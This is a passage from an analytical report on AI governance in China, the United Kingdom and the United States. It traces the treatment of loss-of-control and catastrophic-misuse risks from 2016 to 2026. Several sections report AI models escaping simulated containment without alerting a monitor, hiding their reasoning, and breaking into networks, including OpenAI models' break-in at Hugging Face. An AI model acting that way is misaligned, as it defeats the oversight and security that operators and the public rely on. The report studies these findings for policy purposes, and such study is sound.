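Growth mattered as well. The regulator's draft of April 2023 would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, published in July, only required them to take measures to improve its accuracy, and the agencies promised to encourage innovation. Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The trade-off resembles the European one, except that the main thing growth must not endanger is state control of political content rather than individual rights.

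### From human control to loss of control

In October 2023, two weeks before Chinese officials attended the British summit at Bletchley Park, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement. In it, the government called for AI to always remain under human control and for countries to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing the technology. The government's concern with control now clearly extended to control over AI itself. It also objected to technological barriers between countries and asked for a larger role for developing countries.

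The AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024 by the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, describes AI that might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. It classes this scenario as an ethical risk, together with discrimination and disruption of the social order. It also warns that AI could help people without expertise build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In its September 2025 revision, the committee added the prevention of loss of control to the guiding principles and gave more attention to open-source models.

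This is almost the scenario that the European group deleted in 2019. But the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but does not specifically require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The vocabulary changed over two years, but very little of that change has so far become binding law.

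### November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no dedicated national AI law. In 2017 the State Council had expected an initial system of AI laws by 2025.

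TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported that the same agency had already promised in July to speed up work on the law, in a statement about the "dynamic balance" between development and security. Wang kept to that balance. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, and in return would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. No published clause yet shows whether "incidents" includes a model that escapes its test environment. China has also written nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), but it is not clear from that total how many concern dangerous capabilities.

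According to Sina Finance's account of the remarks, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang said this year's AI safety incidents showed that no single company or country could solve the problem. The warning also promoted Chinese AI, since Wang added that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international incident.

Two weeks later, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), on the challenges of governing AI globally, says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. As an example of catastrophic misuse, it describes automated attacks in 2026 on the water and electricity systems of several cities.

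Only one sentence of the long essay concerns human survival. Most of the essay is about unequal access to AI, fragmented international institutions and rivalry between states. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shortened version published eleven days later, kept that sentence but dropped the entire discussion of export controls. The editors evidently considered the warning more than a passing remark.

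Party publications had not always taken this line. In June, Yang had called panic about machines replacing humans a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic errors. The two texts differ in status, since the magazine's editors presented the views of Yang and two other scholars for readers' reference. The summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, also happened between the two publications. But the party's main newspaper had already taken up the subject in January, when it published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who had drafted the Beijing principles.

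### Concern, diplomacy or security language

Some readers take the warnings at face value. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects encouraging statements, including a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI wants an international agreement to stop superintelligence, which would need China's cooperation, so it has a reason to read such statements generously. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had no such stake in the *Qiushi* essay. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), he called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan was judging the essay's wording and where it was published, so his comment doesn't establish what the leadership will do.

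On another view, talk of AI risk is a way to gain position. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre on international security in Beijing, applies this view to the United States, Europe and China alike. According to the analysis, American talk of existential risk makes Silicon Valley's companies look indispensable, European talk of ethics extends Europe's expertise in regulation, and the Chinese description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Much of the *Qiushi* essay fits this view. Qing Yuan criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization. China and 28 other countries founded it in Shanghai in July, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* reports. The timing also fits, because Chinese and American officials had agreed to hold talks on AI risks that same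 month.

The essay's proposals are the best evidence for this reading. Qing Yuan warns of a threat to human survival, but recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who expected a catastrophe soon would probably start elsewhere. Still, the advice can be defended. According to Qing Yuan, distrust has blocked cooperation on joint risk assessment, among other areas, and governments that cannot share flood forecasts are unlikely to share the results of dangerous-capability tests.

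Another possible explanation is that Chinese officials extended a vocabulary they already had. The government had promised "safe" and "controllable" technology for years, and officials could apply the word *anquan* to new dangers without announcing a new policy. A Chinese think tank's white paper on AI security, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation*, traces the subject from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to the Asilomar principles, which Western researchers and entrepreneurs supported in 2017. The paper thus treats the Western debate about long-term risk as a matter of security. This explanation accounts well for the wording of the early texts but less well for the *Qiushi* essay, because the essay's sentence on an intelligence explosion with human survival at stake goes beyond any routine use of "controllable".

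These readings can all be partly true, and the words alone are not enough to tell them apart. A law that made Chinese companies pay for safety would be better evidence of concern. Two American commentators, neither a China specialist, doubted in September that China had such concern. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argued that China still had to become "properly scared", and Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, thought that Chinese leaders noted the danger while their companies kept releasing products. Both wrote before the *Qiushi* essay, but no binding rule that would contradict them has appeared since then.

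### The same gap under a different framing

Like the European Commission's proposal and the Canadian bill, China's binding rules of 2021 to 2023 left out loss of control and most catastrophic misuse. Chinese drafters were not mainly choosing between innovation and individual rights. The omission therefore did not require that framing, and the strong version of the hypothesis, that the framing alone caused the gap, is wrong.

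A weaker version of the claim that framing shaped early AI laws still holds, since each framing in these cases came with its own idea of who could be harmed. In Europe it was a person with rights, and in China it was also a state that could lose its grip on public opinion. Neither idea led drafters to address models that nobody had yet seen behave harmfully. Even China's government, which was preoccupied with control, first applied that concern to what people read.

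Two non-binding Chinese texts mentioned advanced AI in 2019, one in a clause from a research institute and the other in a sentence from an expert committee. They are weak evidence that officials and scientists found the subject easier to raise where rights were not the main test of which risks were relevant, because the mentions were brief and the institute's text gave rights a prominent place.

Two of the other explanations fit the Chinese case better. The Chinese rules follow the mandate of the agency that wrote them, as the European ones followed product-safety law. And the official language changed in late 2023, as it did in Europe, and grew stronger in 2026 after models had broken into real systems. That timing suggests that demonstrations of AI's capabilities mattered more than local framing. China is not a fully independent case, since its experts read the same open letters and attended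 the same meetings as experts elsewhere. But they could have adopted the concern from abroad much earlier, and regulators in both Beijing and Brussels left it out of their rules until there were demonstrations to cite.

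## The United Kingdom and the AI summits

In 2021 the British government wrote in its national AI strategy that it took the risk from AI with the wrong goals seriously. Two years later the prime minister warned of human extinction from AI and hosted an international summit on AI safety. Britain also founded a public institute to test the most capable models, but it has relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. Britain is a useful test of the innovation-versus-rights framing because the government changed how it described AI several times while the legal system stayed much the same.

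### How the House of Lords dismissed superintelligence in 2018

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018) after a nine-month inquiry. The committee discussed superintelligent machines but decided that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". These included prejudice built into automated decisions, opaque systems, job losses and large companies' control of data. The committee also asked research funders to make applicants show that they had considered how others might misuse their work.

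The committee had considered superintelligence and judged it less important, which was a defensible view given the evidence available in 2018.

Two of the committee's recommendations had a lasting influence. It advised against AI-specific regulation for the time being and wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors. The government agreed that year. The committee also proposed a global summit on norms for AI. Britain held one five years later, but it dealt mainly with the kind of risk the committee had played down.

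### Why the 2021 passage led to no legal duty

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was a plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". The two ministers who introduced it promised the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world and mentioned no risks from AI. But near the end, the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning very capable AI whose goals conflict with what people want. It also mentioned sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure.

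This passage is evidence against the strong form of the framing hypothesis. More than a year before ChatGPT's release, officials who described AI policy as a matter of growth and public trust still named loss of control and a form of catastrophic misuse as dangers. They gave these dangers about one page out of more than sixty.

The actions listed with the passage all involved study. The Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, and other officials would work with the security services and researchers to understand how to prevent catastrophes. The only legal power the government mentioned was the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block company takeovers. Ministers could use it to stop a hostile buyer from acquiring an AI laboratory, but it would not make the laboratory's models safer.

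The government's general approach to regulation left little room for further measures. The government gave four reasons for relying on existing regulators: the boundaries of AI harms are blurred, the details depend on how AI is used, regulators were already responding, and the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of other technologies. These are sensible reasons to let a financial regulator deal with biased lending, but they don't help with a system that escapes human correction, because that danger isn't specific to any sector.

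Officials acknowledged this weakness in the same strategy. They warned that issues could fall into gaps between regulators, and that AI regulation might become "framed narrowly" around existing laws such as data protection, while the range of harms was much broader. They promised to reconsider the approach in a white paper (a formal statement of policy) and listed three main options: removing existing burdens, keeping the sector-based approach, or adding principles that apply across sectors. None of these would necessarily have imposed a duty on the developer of a powerful model.

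A duty would also have been hard to write in 2021, because nobody had a reliable test for whether a model could evade its operators, and no model then in use seemed close to doing so. Weak evidence and the structure of British regulation explain the lack of a duty better than the framing does, since the framing had not kept the subject out of the strategy.

### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, was due in early 2022 but appeared on 29 March 2023, a week after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, for existing regulators to apply. The government planned no new legislation at first, but might later require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. This duty would have bound the regulators but not the companies.

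Six invented examples illustrated the risks: a pornographic deepfake, dangerous advice from a chatbot, biased lending, household devices that record conversations, disinformation and automated cyberattacks. The cyberattack example comes closest to catastrophic misuse, but it describes phishing by unskilled hackers.

Existential risk appears much later, in a box about a proposed central unit for monitoring AI risks, including "high impact but low probability" dangers such as those from artificial general intelligence or AI's effect on biosecurity. In the next paragraph, the government wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". That is reasonable for faulty insurance pricing, because a regulator can compensate customers and correct the system afterwards, but it is a poor rule for a disaster that nobody could correct. Even so, a researcher quoted by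 CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, found the mention of existential risk encouraging.

The government was more cautious about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. It recognised that they were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit and suggested that the law might one day require companies to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. But in March it considered specific action "premature" because it might stifle innovation. The EU adopted a computing threshold in its negotiations that December.

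### Who advised ministers in 2023

Dunn's New Statesman article *The silent coup* (2026) gives the fullest account of what ministers heard about AI, though most of its sources are unnamed. Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with OpenAI's Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, joined Downing Street in 2022. He told the head of the civil service that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had warned the White House they did not fully understand their own models, and he arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman played Prime Minister Rishi Sunak a deepfake of Sunak's voice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat.

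Geoffrey Hinton met a Cabinet Office minister shortly after ChatGPT's release. Officials had been worrying about chatbots that launch nuclear weapons. According to someone at the meeting, Hinton was more immediately concerned about persuasion, and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do if Donald Trump's tweets had been enough to send a mob to the US Capitol.

At least some of these conversations took place before the white paper was published, but they did not immediately change policy. The white paper had been in preparation since 2021, and its sector-based approach dated from 2018. Rebuilding the regulatory framework would have taken officials much longer than it took the prime minister to announce a summit.

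Matt Clifford, an investor who knew the leaders of the main AI companies, became a link between them and the government. He told *Time* that governments had protocols for communicating with one another but none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023. That spring he helped design the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and he later represented Sunak in preparing the summit. *New National Purpose*, a report from the think tank of former prime minister Tony Blair, also called for a national laboratory to work on safe AI and for rules that would attract start-ups.

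Several of these advisers had commercial ties to the industry. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a campaign group's dossier, pointed out that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. After leaving office, Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* attached conditions to limit the risks from the information and influence he might bring. These ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they do not show that anyone exaggerated the danger.

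Companies wanted different things. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that the focus on safety was putting people off AI. The companies that talked about extreme risk got a policy they could easily accept, since they promised cooperation but took on no legal duties. No available record shows that they asked for that outcome.

Between March and October, Sunak began to describe AI's risks as catastrophic, but his position on legislation did not change. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he wanted other governments to accept this wording at the summit. In a speech on 26 October, he spoke of humanity "losing control of AI completely" and of possible extinction (Heale, 2023, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*). He also promised in the speech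 not to rush to regulate.

### What the Bletchley summit covered

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Critics had complained beforehand of a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus". Gill noted these complaints in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* but gave Sunak credit for trying.

The agreed text was broader than the speech. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with economic growth and human rights, followed by a paragraph on fairness, bias, privacy and accountability, and then one on the most capable models. The paragraph on these models covers deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The governments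 also recognised the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, the language of the March white paper.

The declaration added loss of control and catastrophic misuse to the innovation-versus-rights framing. That probably helped the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, accept the declaration, because each could cite the part it cared about.

A week later, Clifford described the negotiations to Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He attributed the timing to the money going into AI. Companies were expected to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, and even their developers could not predict what they would be able to do.

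He also named three unresolved disputes. Governments disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can inspect but which can't be withdrawn once released, about the concentration of AI companies in a few countries, and about whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues. Clifford considered bias a safety issue. At one session, British researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class.

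On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. China did not take part. Clifford attributed its absence to the need for close security cooperation, since Chinese and Western companies served separate markets.

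Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, reported that there were few details about the promised access. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written shortly afterwards, judged the results close to the best anyone could have expected, but suggested that British influence on AI might already have peaked.

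### From a taskforce for AI capability to a safety institute

The AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in March 2023 to build British capability in large models and secure their benefits. The entrepreneur Ian Hogarth became its chair and recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. By November it had become an institute for testing models built by others. The same money and staff structure could serve either purpose, so the change was much quicker than passing a law.

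Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, gave the committee three reasons for the institute: companies should not assess themselves, commercial pressure might shorten their tests, and the science of testing was so new that it needed public funding. The government committed £100 million over two financial years and promised to maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade.

The institute's early agreements with companies let it test models without the developers recording its questions, which protected secret information that a question about making a weapon could reveal. The institute did not ask for the underlying model files because it aimed to test models in the form the public would use. This is a sensible way to test for misuse, but it misses harm that occurs inside the developer's own systems before release.

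The British institute gained researchers and access without legal powers, while the EU's AI Office got its powers before it had enough staff.

### Seoul, Paris, New Delhi and the Paris Call

Britain arranged for the summits to continue in other countries, and each host changed the subject somewhat.

| Summit | Date | Treatment of extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Declaration on misuse and loss of control; voluntary testing by governments |
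| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise to define intolerable risks and publish plans for avoiding them |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Short mentions in a statement mostly about access, inclusion and sustainability |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | "Safe and trusted AI" is one of seven themes |

The Seoul commitments were the most specific. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. But the companies set these limits themselves, and no one could penalise a company for setting them too high.

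In Paris, about 60 countries signed the final statement, but Britain and the United States refused. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This was partly a complaint that the summit had neglected the risks discussed at Bletchley. Refusing also kept Britain close to the new American administration, which may have been another reason.

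The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley has continued even though the summits moved away from their original focus. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Tarassenko introduced the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026. The report had guidance from 100 experts in 30 countries. Clifford had compared the project to the international panel that reviews climate science. Governments can use the report to agree on the evidence, but it does not commit them to any policy.

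The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security brought extreme risks back into summit diplomacy on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to warn one another of serious incidents, a promise the Bletchley governments had not made, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

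That phrase leaves the decision to the signatories, and the text contains no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States and China had accepted the Bletchley declaration, and Google and Meta had joined its testing statement, but none of the four signed the Call. The Call is therefore more specific about incidents than the Bletchley texts but applies to far fewer of the most important governments and developers.

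### The renamed institute and the missing bill

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology minister, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. By excluding bias, ministers settled in Britain the dispute that Clifford had described in 2023. The institute continued its research on loss of control.

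Britain's security framing now covers both of the risks that early AI policies tended to omit, but it has not led to a law on them. In its February 2024 consultation response, which shares the white paper's title, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Conservative government conceded that every country would eventually have to legislate. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. After the party won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, made a softer promise to seek appropriate legislation. No bill had followed by January 2026.

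Dunn describes a possible turning point in November 2024, when Hassabis told Prime Minister Keir Starmer's cabinet how AI could bring growth and a more productive state. The ministers were facing budget cuts, and the former head of the civil service recalled that they saw AI as "the way out of this problem". Estimates of possible savings ran to £45 billion a year. Hassabis had earlier briefed Sunak, Starmer's predecessor, on an existential threat from AI. The two messages are compatible, but a government that expects AI to relieve pressure on its budget has a strong reason not to burden the companies that supply it. American politics gave ministers another reason to wait.

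Parliament did pass some AI legislation during this period. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, including with AI. As in the EU, a ban of this kind moved ahead while other AI rules were delayed.

Parliamentarians have continued to raise the subject. In January 2026, they debated a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, that autonomous AI systems might "evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). Lord Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. Later that month, in response to a similar question, the government said that the institute would help assess emerging risks and that its findings would inform existing regulators (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

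In a December 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister wrote that the possible development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", and then described the institute's work in building evidence. The answer resembles the 2021 strategy, although the evidence was now far better and a capable organisation was collecting it. The government still expected existing regulators to act on that evidence, even though officials had recognised in 2023 that no single regulator was likely to cover the models concerned.

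### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics of the Bletchley agenda argued that any time spent on extinction takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. This argument is compatible with extreme risks being real. Ministers, officials and newspapers have limited time, and they may spend it on the end of humanity even if a biased welfare system affects far more people this year.

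The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, some about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits. All then rated how worried they were about various effects of AI.

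Participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards.

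The survey also does not settle whether talk of extinction distracted governments from present harms. Respondents can call two problems serious without choosing between them, but governments have limited parliamentary time, specialist staff and ministerial attention. Mian told MPs that the prime minister and technology secretary had spent a "massive amount of time" on the summit. To measure distraction, researchers would have to compare bills, staff and spending on present harms before and after 2023, and show what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

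The British record gives limited support to the critics' claim that concern about extinction displaced action on biased algorithms. The government introduced no law on frontier models, so no such law took up time that Parliament could have spent on bias. Ministers had also declined to legislate on fairness in March 2023, before Sunak began to speak of catastrophe, because they did not want to burden business. The critics' best evidence is the institute's decision in 2025 to stop working on bias, but ministers justified that change by citing security and crime, and the equality and data protection laws that cover biased systems stayed in force.

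### Are the risks speculative?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) say that arguments about existential risk from AI rest on unjustified assumptions. They searched two academic journal databases and found 233 results. After removing duplicates and off-topic papers, they analysed 81 peer-reviewed papers, with at least two of them reading each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed made bold claims with little support, including models of runaway growth and calculations of when catastrophe would strike. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable share tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states. Few examined the infrastructure, companies and political decisions that such futures would require. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible, and that they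 distract regulators from existing harms.

Much of this criticism is fair, because a paper that makes danger depend on machine consciousness gives regulators nothing to measure. But a model can be dangerous without being conscious. In a discussion of future risks, the UK government pointed out that risk comes from what a model can do and how people use it, and that a model could be dangerous without being an artificial general intelligence.

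The sample also limits the conclusion. Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, so it misses later evidence. They selected papers mainly about existential risk, which would exclude an experiment on whether a model can break into a network unless its authors presented it as being about existential risk. They included only peer-reviewed work to ensure quality, which excluded company reports and government tests. They acknowledge that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed work.

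The AI Security Institute's findings from 2026 answer part of the objection. In December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. Before April 2026, no model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, also published in December, found that models increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning. Recent models were also better at escaping weak simulated containment without alerting a monitor that could see only their actions.

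These are measurements of abilities that earlier papers had only assumed. They are also partly in line with Bareis and colleagues' own advice to turn from the worst imaginable outcome to the conditions that would have to exist first. Two such conditions, hacking skill and the ability to evade a monitor, can now be tested.

The findings are stronger evidence on misuse than on loss of control. The hacking tests had no defenders, whereas a real power company might detect the intruder. The models' safeguards were also off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. In the containment tests, researchers told the models to escape, so the results show what they can do when instructed but not how often they would try it unprompted. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that summer is better evidence on that point, but it caused no catastrophe. Nobody has shown that a model could keep control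 of stolen computers for months while people tried to shut it down. The tests also give no probability of extinction, so Bareis and colleagues' criticism of papers that claim to calculate one still applies.

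## United States federal policy from 2016 to 2026

In October 2016, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described machines that escape human control but advised against letting that prospect shape policy. President Biden later imposed duties on the developers of the most capable models. President Trump revoked those duties, but his administration then began testing such models itself. By 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model.

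### Why officials set superintelligence aside in 2016

The White House report on the future of artificial intelligence followed four workshops, one of them on safety and control, and a public request for comments. According to Inside Privacy's *White House releases report on the future of artificial intelligence*, officials identified many ways AI could add to economic growth and social welfare. They also wanted AI systems to be "governable", open and consistent with human values, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

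MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the White House report's passage on superintelligence. Officials described machines that design ever more intelligent successors until they far surpass people. In their scenario, if such machines controlled critical systems, humans would at best lose control of their destiny and at worst go extinct. The officials noted that science fiction had long used this scenario and that some industry leaders had recently expressed the same fear.

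*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy" and gave two reasons. Private-sector experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away, and the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. In both cases, the report recommended that the government work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

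The second reason is stronger than it looks because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Better computer security is useful whether or not machines ever rebel. But the argument fails for some policies. For example, requiring developers to test whether a model can evade their controls is justified only if that danger is real. In 2016 no model was worth testing this way, so the two sets of policies probably did coincide, but by 2023 they no longer did.

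Officials asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI was approaching. The researchers suggested three signs: a single system that handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, one method that replaces several specialised ones, and progress on problems such as applying what a system has learned to new tasks. GPT-3 arguably showed all three to some degree in 2020.

MIRI also published a selection of the comments. It chose ones about safety and long-term outcomes, so they do not show the balance of opinion. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient, and that people who misuse AI deserved more scrutiny. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language unless someone could quantify the risk. But a respondent from Boeing thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".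 The main association of AI researchers reported that most of its field doubted superintelligence, but also asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also suggested limits on automated decisions too fast for people to monitor.

Obama told *Wired* that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats and that later generations would be able to see general AI coming. MIRI, which was more worried than almost anyone, still called the report "very promising" because it recommended research.

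This episode suggests that the innovation-versus-rights framing did not keep officials from seeing the risk of losing control of AI. They described the danger more vividly than the European expert group did two years later. They set it aside, explaining that their reasons were the evidence and the likely timing.

### Four documents from 2019 to 2023

The next two administrations issued four documents that show how the federal list of harms changed.

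| Document | Main harms named | Remedy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI leadership, February 2019 | Loss of American leadership; also threats to privacy and civil liberties | Research, data, technical standards, training | Binds federal agencies |
| Guidance to agencies on regulating AI, November 2020 | Rules that needlessly hold back innovation; also unfairness and unsafe products | Ten principles, including a weighing of costs and benefits | Directs agencies, with no duties for companies |
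| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | Discrimination, loss of privacy, unsafe or unexplained automated decisions | Five protections, including the option of a human decision-maker | None |
| Executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, October 2023 | Discrimination, fraud and job losses; also weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control | Guidance for agencies; reports from developers of the most powerful models | Binds agencies, with reporting duties for some companies |

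President Donald Trump's 2019 executive order presented AI mainly as a contest between countries. It also required the White House budget office to advise agencies on regulation, which led to the 2020 guidance. In it, officials warned agencies against holding AI to a standard so high that the public would lose its benefits. They also chose to exclude general AI from the guidance and said so in the text.

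Innovation was the dominant frame in these two documents, as it was in most of the federal documents from 2016 to 2020 that the researcher Daniel Schiff studied.

President Joe Biden's science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. It is the clearest American example of the rights framing. Its protections apply to automated systems that could significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Under it, a person turned down for a loan could ask for an explanation and a human reviewer. In the Blueprint, human control means being able to appeal to a human. The document does not address whether operators could switch the system off.

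Most of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with familiar subjects, such as discrimination in housing and the effects of AI on workers. But it also defined a class of powerful models by three dangers: helping people without expertise to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling major cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to report the training, its security measures and its safety test results to the government. South Korea later adopted the same threshold.

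Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so his executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The act could support a reporting requirement, but the order gave no official the power to stop the release of an AI model. Existing law therefore limited how Biden could address the danger, but he could still identify it in the order.

The order came two days before the Bletchley summit, and its new content fits that year's opportunity for new AI policy. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI was then openly calling for licences for powerful models. Some observers suspected that money had helped create the opportunity.

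### The dispute over advisers paid by philanthropy

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes included preventing AI disasters and whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Two months later, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft the reporting requirements in Biden's order.

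The critics said the fellows drew attention from present harms to speculative ones. They also complained of self-interest, arguing that licences would protect leading developers from smaller competitors and noting that Moskovitz had invested in one of those leading developers, Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' work or promote a policy agenda. Its defenders could also point out that Congress has few technical staff and that outside organisations have paid for science fellows there for decades. Technology companies also fund fellows; Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, helped pay for a group of AI fellows that the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Congress.

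The reports show that people with this funding had access, and that those at RAND also contributed text. This is better evidence of influence than exists for most of the European lobbying. The White House had described the same danger in 2016, six years before Horizon placed its first fellows, so this evidence does not show that the funding created the concern. The funding probably mattered more for the remedy, because when officials wanted to act in 2023, researchers who had spent years on the subject could give them a computing threshold and a list of tests.

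The events of 2026 also help test whether philanthropy was the main cause of federal attention to extreme risks. If it was, that attention should have stayed low under an administration hostile to the people involved. Attention did fall for a time.

### The revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety". In *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), Axios recalled the speech and wrote that Trump's administration had spent its first year dismantling every meaningful safety effort built by Biden's.

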